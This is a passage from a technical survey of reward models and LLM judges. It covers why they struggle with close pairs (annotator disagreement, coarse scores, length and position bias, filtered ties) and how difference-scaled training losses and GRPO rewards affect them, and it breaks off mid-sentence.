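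In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagreed, using individual ratings from two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3, has 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The average rating of such a pair may be close to zero, so the responses look nearly equal even though some annotators saw a clear winner.

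The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. These are the most common ones, with the share of sampled pairs in which each played a part (a pair could have several causes):

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
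| Format | a numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | a user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, and one response describes the server while the other acts as one | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | a wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |
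| How to refuse | two ways of rejecting the premise of a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, rather than mistakes, explain most disagreements. The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6). Still, errors contributed to the disagreement in at most a quarter of the sampled pairs in either dataset.

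Adding raters would give a more precise estimate of how many people prefer the short answer about necklaces, but it would not make that answer better for someone who wants details. For such a pair, the right verdict depends on what the user wants, which is not given in the prompt or the label.

Fixed weights can rank nearly equal outputs, but the ranking depends on the weights the developer chose, and some outputs still tie. Some developers score outputs against a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a set number of points. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) includes a short proof that two outputs with the same points total always get the same reward, whichever criteria they meet. For example, a medical answer that earns 2 points for the correct dose would tie with one that earns 1 point for clarity and 1 for a friendly tone.

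### Scores that are too coarse

Coarse scores produce ties even when one output is better. *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with proposals for research projects, taking most of the labels from peer reviews and citation counts of the papers behind the proposals. It tested 21 judges that score each proposal separately. Language models that had to give whole-number ratings often tied on more than 40% to 60% of pairs. Scalar reward models tied far less often, and IdeaReward, the paper's own scalar model trained for this task, tied on 0.6% to 0.7% of the pairs labeled from peer reviews. IRPM's judge, which can use decimals, tied on 8.2% of benchmark pairs.

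Finer scores did not make the scalar models more accurate, however. These are the results on the pairs from peer reviews, with half credit for ties:

| Judge | Scores | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | continuous | 50.4% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | continuous | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | whole numbers | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | whole numbers | 62.8% |
| IdeaReward-Qwen | continuous | 67.8% |

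A continuous score can represent a small difference in quality, but it doesn't help a judge detect one. The two general-purpose scalar models almost never tied, but they did no better than chance. The language models did better despite their ties. If ties get half credit, a judge that ties on half of the pairs and scores 60% overall must be right on 70% of the other pairs.

IdeaReward does both, but it also learned from 19,670 pairs of research proposals, so we can't tell from the experiment how much its finer scores contributed. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 usually chose correctly between responses it had scored identically, which is better evidence that coarse scores can hide differences a judge can detect.

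Most of the other judges could tell the worst rejected submissions from the rest, but had trouble ranking the better ones. Some of this trouble may come from the labels, which were based on reviews or citations. In a sample of 200 cases, people who compared the proposals directly chose the same top proposal as the labels 84.5% of the time.

### When length or style outweighs quality

A bias that makes little difference to distant pairs can decide close ones. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, describe this with an extended Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a judge prefers answer $a$, shown first, to answer $b$ is

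$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big).$$

Here θ is an answer's quality, and $x$ is 1 if the answer contains impressive-sounding elaboration and 0 if it is plain. The number $c$ measures how strongly the judge favors elaboration, and κ how strongly it favors the first position. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers estimated $c$ at 1.78. Leaving position aside, suppose this judge compares a plain answer with a worse but elaborate one. If the quality gap is 3, it picks the plain answer 77% of the time, since σ(3 − 1.78) is 0.77. If the gap is 0.5, it picks the plain answer only 22% of the time.

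Repeating the comparison doesn't help, because the bias towards elaborate answers pushes every verdict the same way. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, with exactly five fully correct answers in each set. A ranking based on Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts found only half of those five, even when it used all the comparisons. Across 15 judges, the bias was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate answer in every test pair with equal content but marked answers down for obvious padding, so the bias was not simply a preference for more words.

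*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can ignore style when one response contains a subtle error. One example uses three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. The second wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", and the third repeats this error in a slightly longer response. A scalar model scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66. The error lowered the score by only 0.01, and the longest response scored highest despite being wrong.

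GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong responses for most of the benchmark, so a judge cannot succeed by recognizing the better writer. For chat questions, the researchers prompted it to insert factual errors into correct responses, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled several solutions and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. They then produced each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Every combination of a right and a wrong response gives nine comparisons per prompt:

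| | Wrong response is short | Wrong response is detailed | Wrong response is detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right response is short | normal | hard | hard |
| Right response is detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Right response is detailed and formatted | easy | easy | normal |

A judge that ignored style would be equally accurate on easy and hard pairs. In 2024, the leading model was far from this. The table compares it with a model that had the opposite problem, and with three newer models that Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained for *Skywork-Reward-V2*:

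| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 40 million pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The 2024 Skywork model scored 28.4% on hard mathematics pairs, well below chance, so style was leading it to the wrong answer. The last model in the table, also a scalar model of the same size, is nearly as accurate on hard pairs as on easy ones. Training data probably explain most of the improvement. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model trained on the older Skywork data scored only 42.4% on hard pairs, about the same as a 27-billion-parameter model from the older series.

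The two responses in each RM-Bench pair are worded similarly, but one is right and the other is wrong, so they may differ a lot in quality. High scores therefore show that training can teach a judge to find small errors and ignore style, but not that the judge can choose between two correct answers of slightly different quality.

Correcting for style can also go too far. Some reward models score several attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, and add them up with weights. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) splits the difference between two responses' totals into useful qualities and style:

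$$\Delta r = \sum_{k} w_k\,\Delta h_k + w_{\text{verb}}\,\Delta h_{\text{verb}} + w_{\text{comp}}\,\Delta h_{\text{comp}}$$

The sum covers useful qualities such as correctness, and the last two terms cover verbosity and complexity. If verbosity has a negative weight, a long correct response can score lower than a short wrong one, which makes the easy pairs hard to rank. When the styles match, the last two terms should be zero, but small errors in the verbosity and complexity scores can still outweigh a small difference in correctness.

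Reward models learn some of these habits from people. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that raters' preferred responses tend to be longer, so length becomes a stand-in for quality. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, tests a judge's length bias more fairly by comparing it with that of human raters. GPT-4o-mini favored longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, and Phi-4-mini 2.0 points less. But this comparison can't detect a bias that judges and raters share.

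### When position decides

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested how judges choose between summaries of nearly equal length. Four language models summarized 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four judges compared every pair of summaries in both orders. With the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the time, and the average difference was 13 to 14 words. The models then revised their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length. After that, the longer summary won 57% of the time, and the average difference was about one word. Some of the drop in win rate may be due to the revisions, which could have changed the summaries' content.

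The judges had to name a winner, and in 24% to 53% of pairs they chose the same position in both orders, so swapping the summaries changed the winner. Which position they favored depended on where the article appeared in the prompt:

| Judge | Article first: chose the first summary twice | Article first: chose the second summary twice | Article last: chose the first summary twice | Article last: chose the second summary twice |
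|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge more often favored the summary next to the article. Random inconsistency could explain some of the reversals, but not a split of 52.3% to 1.0%.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge falls back on position when it has to choose and can't find a difference in quality. Their data only partly support this. If they are right, reversals should be most common for the most similar summaries, but the reversed pairs were only negligibly more similar than the others (0.876 against 0.868, where 1 is identical). The researchers reply that all their pairs were very similar. The study has no pairs with a large quality gap and no labels for the better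 summary, so it can't show that position matters less when the gap is large. However, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the quality gap is small.

Position may have the most influence when a judge sees a difference that it can't evaluate, rather than when it sees no difference. In another version of the test, the judges wrote an analysis first and could call two summaries equal. Swapping the order of the summaries still changed a median of 42.7% of verdicts on informativeness, compared with only 4.0% on fluency. The judges often called the summaries equally fluent, but the summaries contained different facts, and the judges struggled to decide which facts mattered more.

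Position bias varies too much between judges to be an unavoidable result of close quality. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs shown in both orders and measured how far the first response's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. But a judge with a low average can still change many verdicts when the order is swapped. When the article came after the summaries, GPT-OSS-120b chose whichever summary was first in both orders for 11.3% of pairs, and whichever was second for 12.3%. Its position bias by this measure would be only half a point, although the order changed its verdict in almost a quarter of pairs.

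Position bias affects only judges that read both outputs together. The wording of instructions can also sway generative judges. When Yagubyan reworded two judges' instructions without changing the meaning, their most common verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested.

### What training data leave out

Many datasets contain few pairs labeled as equal because developers remove ties and divided votes before training. NVIDIA, for example, did not train on the HelpSteer3 pairs with an overall preference of 0. This filtering makes the labels cleaner but removes the pairs that could teach a model when to give two outputs nearly the same score.

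A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can learn to score equally good answers the same if its training data include such pairs. Suppose a hundred pairs each contain a short answer and a long one of the same quality, and raters prefer the short one in half of them. The loss is lowest when the model scores short and long answers the same. If a filter keeps only the pairs where a clear majority of raters agreed, and most of those happen to favor the long answer, the model learns to score long answers higher.

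Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models recognize ties. They took pairs that most annotators had called equal and pairs on which annotators agreed about the winner, and used the difference in scores to calculate how likely each model thought its own favorite was to win. A good model would be near 50% on the ties:

| Reward model, tested on MultiPref | Annotators agreed on a winner | Most annotators called it a tie |
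|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 84% | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on majority labels | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on every annotator's vote | 67% | 58% |

Training on every vote brought the model's confidence on ties closer to 50%, but also lowered its confidence on pairs with a clear winner. The gap between the two shrank from 13 points to 9, so the model became less confident overall and no better at distinguishing ties from clear winners.

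A similar problem arose when annotators disagreed. The researchers trained another scalar model to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, which run from 1 to 5. It scored the two responses almost as far apart when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses (an average difference of 1.34) as when they agreed on a winner (1.57).

Labels that record the strength of a preference may help. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), models trained on graded preferences, such as "slightly better" and "much better", made less confident predictions when the preference was subtle. Some of the overconfidence on close pairs therefore seems to come from labels that record only which output won.

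### Which causes can be removed

The causes differ in which judges they affect and in what would remove them:

| Cause | Judges affected | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge misses an error or another real difference | all | a better judge |
| Length and style bias | all | a better judge, and labels that don't reward length or style for their own sake |
| Position bias | those that read both outputs together | a better judge |
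| Coarse scores | mainly generative judges that write scores | a finer scale, if the judge can detect the difference |
| No examples of equality in training | all trained judges | training data with ties and divided votes |
| Chance errors in the labels | all | more raters for each pair |
| Raters with different priorities | all | a prompt or criteria that make the priorities clear; otherwise there is no single winner |
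| Outputs of equal quality | all | nothing, as a tie is the right verdict |

One label per pair can't distinguish between these causes, but repeated votes with the option of a tie could. If raters consistently agree with one another but not with the judge, the judge is probably wrong, unless the raters share a bias. If the same rater gives different answers on different days, the label is noisy. If each rater is consistent but they prefer different outputs, their priorities differ. If most raters choose a tie, probably neither output is better.

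## What happens when a judge is trained to weigh pairs by their rating difference?

The Bradley–Terry loss treats all labels alike, whether raters called an output "slightly better" or "much better". A difference-scaled objective is a training loss or reward whose size depends on the rating difference. Developers have tried several, because strength of preference is extra information and because raters probably make fewer mistakes about pairs that differ a lot. Gains in overall accuracy have ranged from zero to about 3 percentage points. It is much less clear whether these objectives help on close pairs, because several of them give those pairs less influence on training and most experiments don't break down accuracy by rating difference.

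### Margin and scaled losses

Let $\Delta = r_c - r_r$ be the preferred output's lead, meaning its score minus the score of the rejected output. Let $m$ be the strength of preference: 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". These are the plain Bradley–Terry loss and two variants that use $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plain}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\,\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

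Meta introduced the margin loss in *Llama 2*, with its own margin values. NVIDIA's researchers introduced the scaled loss, which has the same effect as training the model on a "much better" pair three times.

The gradient determines how hard training pushes the two scores apart. Its size is $\sigma(-\Delta)$ for the plain loss, $\sigma(m-\Delta)$ for the margin loss and $m\,\sigma(-\Delta)$ for the scaled loss. Here it is for a slight preference ($m=1$) and a strong one ($m=3$):

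| Current lead of the preferred output | Plain, any strength | Margin, slight | Margin, strong | Scaled, slight | Scaled, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (judge clearly wrong) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 2.86 |
| 0 (equal scores) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| 3 (judge clearly right) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

When the judge scores both outputs equally, the gradient for a strong preference is 1.3 times that for a slight one under the margin loss, and three times under the scaled loss. The scaled loss has its greatest effect on strong preferences that the judge gets wrong. The margin loss's gradient never exceeds 1, but it persists longer as the preferred output's lead grows. When a strongly preferred output leads by 3 points, the margin loss's gradient is still about ten times that of the plain loss.

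The margin loss also changes the probabilities that the scores imply. Suppose raters compare many similar pairs and slightly prefer the first kind of answer in 60% of them and the second kind in 40%. The plain and scaled losses are lowest when the first kind's score leads by about 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. The margin loss is lowest at a lead of about 0.73, which corresponds to 67%. A judge trained with the margin loss therefore becomes overconfident about close pairs.

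Now suppose the raters are evenly split, but those who prefer the first kind of answer prefer it strongly and the others prefer the second only slightly. A judge trained with the plain loss gives both kinds the same score. The first kind scores 1.1 higher with the scaled loss and 1.0 higher with the margin loss, so both of these losses can turn the strength of raters' preferences into a difference in scores.

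### NVIDIA's comparison of the three losses

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained scalar models with all three losses on the same pairs. Their dataset, the predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, uses the same scale and nearly the same filtering rules. They excluded the pairs with an overall preference of 0, about 22% of the total, which left 6,766 pairs for training.

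Their guidelines defined each preference strength for annotators. "Slightly better" is for responses that follow the instructions equally well and are equally correct, but differ a little in clarity or format. If nothing else separates the two, annotators should pick the shorter one. "Much better" is for cases such as a correct answer paired with an incorrect one. Weighting strong preferences more heavily therefore also gives correctness more weight and style less.

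The researchers built every judge from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one set of runs they started from this model directly. In the other they started from a version that had already learned to predict raters' helpfulness scores, and that scored 93.0% on RewardBench by itself. These are the results on RewardBench:

| Starting point | Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
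| Language model | plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Language model | margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Language model | scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness predictor | plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Helpfulness predictor | margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness predictor | scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The scaled loss beat the plain one by 1.2 points from the first starting point and by 1.0 from the second. From the second, it was also the only loss that improved on the helpfulness predictor. The margin loss made little difference overall. Some of these differences may be luck, because they are small and the researchers chose the learning rate and the saved version of each model by its RewardBench score.

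Chat-Hard is the category most like a test of close pairs, because Wang and colleagues describe it as comparing good responses with great ones. The scaled loss raised accuracy on it by about 3 points from both starting points. But Chat-Hard has no measure of how far apart the responses are in quality, and GPT-4 supplied some of the labels. The 3-point gain could also have come from the easier pairs in the category.

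Cleaner labels helped about as much as the scaled loss. The best scaled model's score dropped from 93.7% to 92.7% when the researchers kept pairs they would otherwise have filtered out because annotators disagreed widely, and to 92.3% when they also used every annotation instead of the three that agreed most.

How the researchers measured the rating difference also mattered. Annotators had rated each response separately for helpfulness before comparing the two, so the researchers could also calculate $m$ by subtracting one rating from the other. With these labels, the scaled model reached 92.9%, slightly below its starting point. Subtraction loses information, particularly about close pairs. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still preferred one overall 45.5% of the time.

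The researchers also adapted the three losses to train chatbots directly from the pairs, using DPO. The chatbots scored 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9% on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests. The margin of error was about 3 points, so the choice of loss made no measurable difference on that test. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used the scaled loss again for the scalar judges in HelpSteer3-Preference, citing the earlier comparison.

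### ResponseRank: learning from the order of strengths

Both losses treat $m$ as a real quantity, so "much better" is three times as strong as "slightly better" for every rater. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption. Its method needs only the order of the strengths, and compares them only within groups where that order should be reliable, such as pairs judged by the same annotator. The order can also indicate which of two responses is better when nobody has compared them. If a rater strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C.

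For each group, the method sorts the pairs from the strongest preference to the weakest and adds an imaginary pair with a lead of 0 at the end. It then trains the reward model so that the leads it gives to the pairs follow this order. For a group with one strong preference and one weak one, whose leads are $s_1$ and $s_2$, training maximizes the probability

$$P = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

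The 1 in each denominator is the imaginary pair's term, since $e^0 = 1$. In a group with a single pair, the probability reduces to $\sigma(s)$, so the method is the same as Bradley–Terry.

When all scores are equal, ResponseRank pushes the strong pair's scores apart with a gradient of 0.67 and the weak pair's with a gradient of 0.17. If the judge then learns to give both pairs a lead of 3, training still widens the strong pair's lead but narrows the weak pair's with a gradient of 0.44. The margin and scaled losses never narrow the lead of a correctly ranked pair. ResponseRank can therefore teach a judge directly that a close pair should get similar scores, even when every label for such pairs has the same winner.

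In simulations with artificial raters whose preferences and response times were known, ResponseRank needed only 61% to 83% as much data as Bradley–Terry to perform equally well. On real data, the results depended on what Kaufmann and colleagues used as the sign of a strong preference. They tried three signals on MultiPref and trained 30 models for each:

| Sign of a strong preference | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with Bradley–Terry |
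|---|---|
| More of the four annotators agree | 3.0 points higher |
| The annotator states a clear preference, not a slight one | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| The annotator answers faster | no useful improvement |

Response time can indicate preference strength in psychology experiments because people usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. Here annotators also had to rate several aspects of each response and justify their choice, which may have hidden this pattern. Stated strength had only two levels, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the statements were unreliable. As a check, they trained models on shuffled strengths. These models beat Bradley–Terry on held-out MultiPref pairs but not on RewardBench 2, so part of the improvement on MultiPref came from the form of the loss rather than from information about strength.

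Annotator agreement was the best signal, but four annotators may agree either because one response is much better or because the difference is small but easy to see. Either way, the label is more likely to be right than after a split vote, so the 3-point gain may come from relying more on trustworthy labels rather than from learning how much better one response is. Using agreement also requires several annotators for every pair.

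### Rewards for generative judges

Developers train many generative judges with a reward that ignores the rating difference. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues trained Meta's *J1* family of judges (2025) with a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. DeepSeek-GRM similarly uses a reward of +1 or −1. J1's training pairs had no ratings. For chat requests, a language model wrote the worse response by answering an altered version of the request. For mathematics problems, the worse response was a solution with the wrong answer.

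Training with this simple reward on 22,000 such pairs raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on PPE Correctness from 65.7% to 72.9%, and an 8-billion-parameter one's from 54.7% to 59.2%. In a variant for the smaller judge, a verdict earned the reward only if the judge was right in both orders. The share of pairs whose verdict changed with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7%, and the share judged correctly in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. Accuracy in a single order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%.

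Whitehouse and colleagues also trained pairwise and pointwise versions of J1 that write scores. As with DeepSeek-GRM, only the order of the two scores affects the reward, so training doesn't push either version to make the size of the difference meaningful. The pairwise version used only a few different scores and put larger gaps between the two responses' scores than the pointwise version did.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, added rewards that do depend on size. Their judge reads both responses and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The reference scores come from GPT-4. Apart from points for correct formatting, the reward has three parts. The judge earns 2 points for the right winner, or for a tie when the reference scores are tied, and loses 1.5 points otherwise. It earns 1 point if both scores match the reference exactly, or 0.6 if it has the right winner and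 its two errors add up to no more than 2. Finally, it earns a bonus $b$ for a wide enough difference:

$$b = 0.2\cdot[\text{right winner}]\cdot\big[\,|a_1-a_2| \ge |t_1-t_2|\,\big]$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the judge's scores, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the reference scores, and each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. Some examples show how the parts combine:

| Reference scores | Judge's scores | Winner | Accuracy of scores | Width bonus | Total |
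|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 | 8 and 7 | +2 | +1 | +0.2 | 3.2 |
| 8 and 7 | 10 and 1 | +2 | 0 | +0.2 | 2.2 |
| 8 and 7 | 7 and 8 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 9 and 3 | 8 and 4 | +2 | +0.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 9 and 3 | 10 and 2 | +2 | +0.6 | +0.2 | 2.8 |

The judge's errors in the last two rows are the same size, but it earns more for exaggerating the difference than for understating it. For reference scores of 8 and 7, every correct verdict earns the bonus, because two different whole numbers are always at least 1 apart. So the bonus can't help the judge learn about the closest pairs. The reward for accurate scores can help, because it discourages a verdict of 10 and 1.

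The 7-billion-parameter judge matched human labels on 75.8% of PandaLM's test pairs without these last two parts and on 78.3% with them. Chen and colleagues removed both together, so either could have caused the difference. PandaLM's labels are win, tie or loss, so they can't be used to tell whether the improvement came from close pairs.

A third approach penalizes the distance from the rated difference in both directions. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe an unreleased judge for Indian languages that they built from Google's Gemma 4. It writes a helpfulness score for each response and then a ranking that shows which is better and by how much, with no option for a tie. Most of its training data are pairs in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, which the model Gemini Flash labeled on a seven-point scale. If $d_r$ is the error in the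 ranking and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the errors in the two scores, the main part of the reward is

$$R = 4\cdot[\text{right winner}] - 1.2\,H_{1.5}(d_r) - 0.6\,\big[H_1(d_1) + H_1(d_2)\big].$$

The function $H$, called the Huber loss, grows with the square of small errors and in a straight line for large ones:

$$H_\delta(d) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}d^2 & \text{if } |d| \le \delta,\\ \delta\,(|d| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

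The judge loses 0.6 points if its ranking is off by one step and 2.25 if it is off by two. It therefore loses points for calling a slightly better response much better, even though it picked the right winner. It also loses more for picking the wrong winner when the rated difference is large, because its ranking is then further from the label. The judge loses another 0.5 points if its scores contradict its ranking, and it gets −8 for a verdict that a program can't read.

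The finished judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, against 87.3% for an NVIDIA judge about nine times its size. Its largest lead was on the hard pairs, 86.4% against 77.4%, but these test resistance to misleading style, not small quality gaps. Raj and colleagues don't report results for a version without the penalties for distance, so it's unclear whether those penalties helped. They found that the judge's rankings kept getting closer to the labels after its accuracy at picking the winner stopped improving.

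### Why GRPO can cancel the rating difference

The scaled loss has an obvious counterpart for generative judges, which is to multiply the reward by the rating difference. With standard GRPO this would have almost no effect. Suppose a judge writes four judgements of a pair with rating difference $g$. Three are right and earn $+g$, and one is wrong and earns $-g$. The average and standard deviation are

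$$\text{mean} = \frac{3g - g}{4} = \frac{g}{2}, \qquad \text{std} = \sqrt{\frac{3\,(g/2)^2 + (3g/2)^2}{4}} = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\,g.$$

The advantages are therefore

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{g - g/2}{\sqrt{3}\,g/2} = 0.577, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{-g - g/2}{\sqrt{3}\,g/2} = -1.732.$$

The rating difference $g$ appears in every term and cancels, so a pair that raters labelled "much better" changes the judge as much as one they labelled "slightly better". The same happens with any other mix of right and wrong judgements, because all the rewards in a group come from the same pair and share the same $g$. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, so $g$ still has a tiny effect.

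If GRPO subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the multiplier $g$ still scales the advantages. They are 0.5 and −1.5 with $g = 1$, and 1.5 and −4.5 with $g = 3$. A developer who wants to keep the division can multiply the advantages instead of the rewards, or show the judge the strongly rated pairs more often.

In J1's experiments, Whitehouse and colleagues tried a negative reward for wrong verdicts in place of 0. Because of the same cancellation, this should not change the advantages in standard GRPO, as long as every judgement counts as either right or wrong. Yet accuracy fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs about following detailed instructions, and rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench. If J1's training used the standard formula, these changes are mostly chance. In that case, differences of a few points between single training runs,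 including JudgeLRM's 2.5 points, are weak evidence that a new reward improves accuracy.

A penalty on the judge's own stated difference doesn't cancel, because it varies between judgements of the same pair. Suppose a judgement earns 1 for the right winner or −1 for the wrong one, and loses 0.25 for each point between the difference it states and the rated difference. Here are four invented judgements, first for a pair with a rating difference of 1 and then for one with a rating difference of 3:

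| Judge's stated difference | Reward if the rating difference is 1 | Advantage | Reward if the rating difference is 3 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| −1 (wrong winner) | −1.50 | −1.66 | −2.00 | −1.73 |

Training favors the judgement with the smallest lead for the close pair and judgements with a stated difference of 2 or 4 for the distant pair.

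Penalties like this also help when every judgement in a group chooses the same winner, as happened in 78% of the groups that Raj and colleagues sampled. The judge would learn nothing from these groups with a right-or-wrong reward, but a penalty still separates the better judgements from the worse. However, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in reward. Suppose all four judgements of a close pair pick the right winner, but three state a difference of 1 and the fourth states a difference of 2. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.75, and the advantages are 0.577 for the first three and −1.732 for the last. Training then discourages a slight exaggeration as strongly as it would discourage a wrong verdict.

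Raj and colleagues avoided this by subtracting the average without dividing. In the example, the advantages shrink to 0.06 and −0.19, while a wrong verdict among three right ones with no penalties would still get an advantage of −1.5. JudgeLRM does divide, so if all its judgements of a pair are right and equally accurate but one misses the width bonus, losing those 0.2 points has the same effect on training as a wrong verdict.

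### Do close pairs benefit?

*Llama 2* has the most direct evidence, because Meta's researchers trained their helpfulness model with and without the margin and compared accuracy at each strength of preference. The margin helped mainly on pairs in which raters saw a clear difference. A larger margin helped a little more on those pairs but reduced accuracy on the most similar ones. All the changes were small. The other studies' main results give accuracy only overall or by subject, so a gain could come entirely from pairs with large rating differences.

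The scaled loss should produce this pattern too, because it reduces the influence of slight preferences on training. In HelpSteer2-Preference, slight preferences make up about 43% of the pairs with a winner. When the judge scores both responses in each pair equally, these pairs have 43% of the influence under the plain loss and between 20% and 27% under the scaled loss. The exact share depends on how many of the other pairs are labeled "better" and how many "much better".

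Wang and colleagues argue that this protects the judge from labeling errors, which should be more common among slight preferences. They don't test it, but a rough calculation shows how it could work. Suppose the labels are right for 70% of slight preferences and 95% of stronger ones, and the stronger ones have an average weight of 2.5. Wrong labels then have 16% of the influence under the plain loss and 11% under the scaled loss. But the influence of correct labels on slight preferences also falls, from 30% to 16%. The scaled loss reduces the influence of right and wrong labels on slight preferences equally, so wrong labels still account for 30% of what the judge learns from them.

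A judge can still improve on close pairs if what it learns from distant pairs also applies to them. For example, a judge that learns from obvious cases to check facts may also notice a small factual error. Such transfer seems less likely for pairs that differ only in clarity or format, which is how NVIDIA's guidelines define a slight preference. But giving close pairs less weight may do little harm if their labels are very noisy. When researchers trained scalar models only on the pairs in Anthropic's data where the preferred response's lead was near zero, the models did no better than guessing.

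The imbalance also shrinks during training. Once a "much better" pair has a lead of 3, the scaled loss has a gradient magnitude of only 0.14 for that pair, compared with 0.40 for a "slightly better" pair with a lead of 0.4. The plain loss also shifts weight toward undecided pairs, and one method for generative judges is designed mainly to do this.

Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, call the method BTPO, and an earlier version of the paper called it DWRL. The judge reads one response, writes its reasoning and then answers the question "Is this response good?" The probability of "Yes" is the score. If this probability is $p^+$ for the preferred response and $p^-$ for the rejected one, the pair's weight in training is

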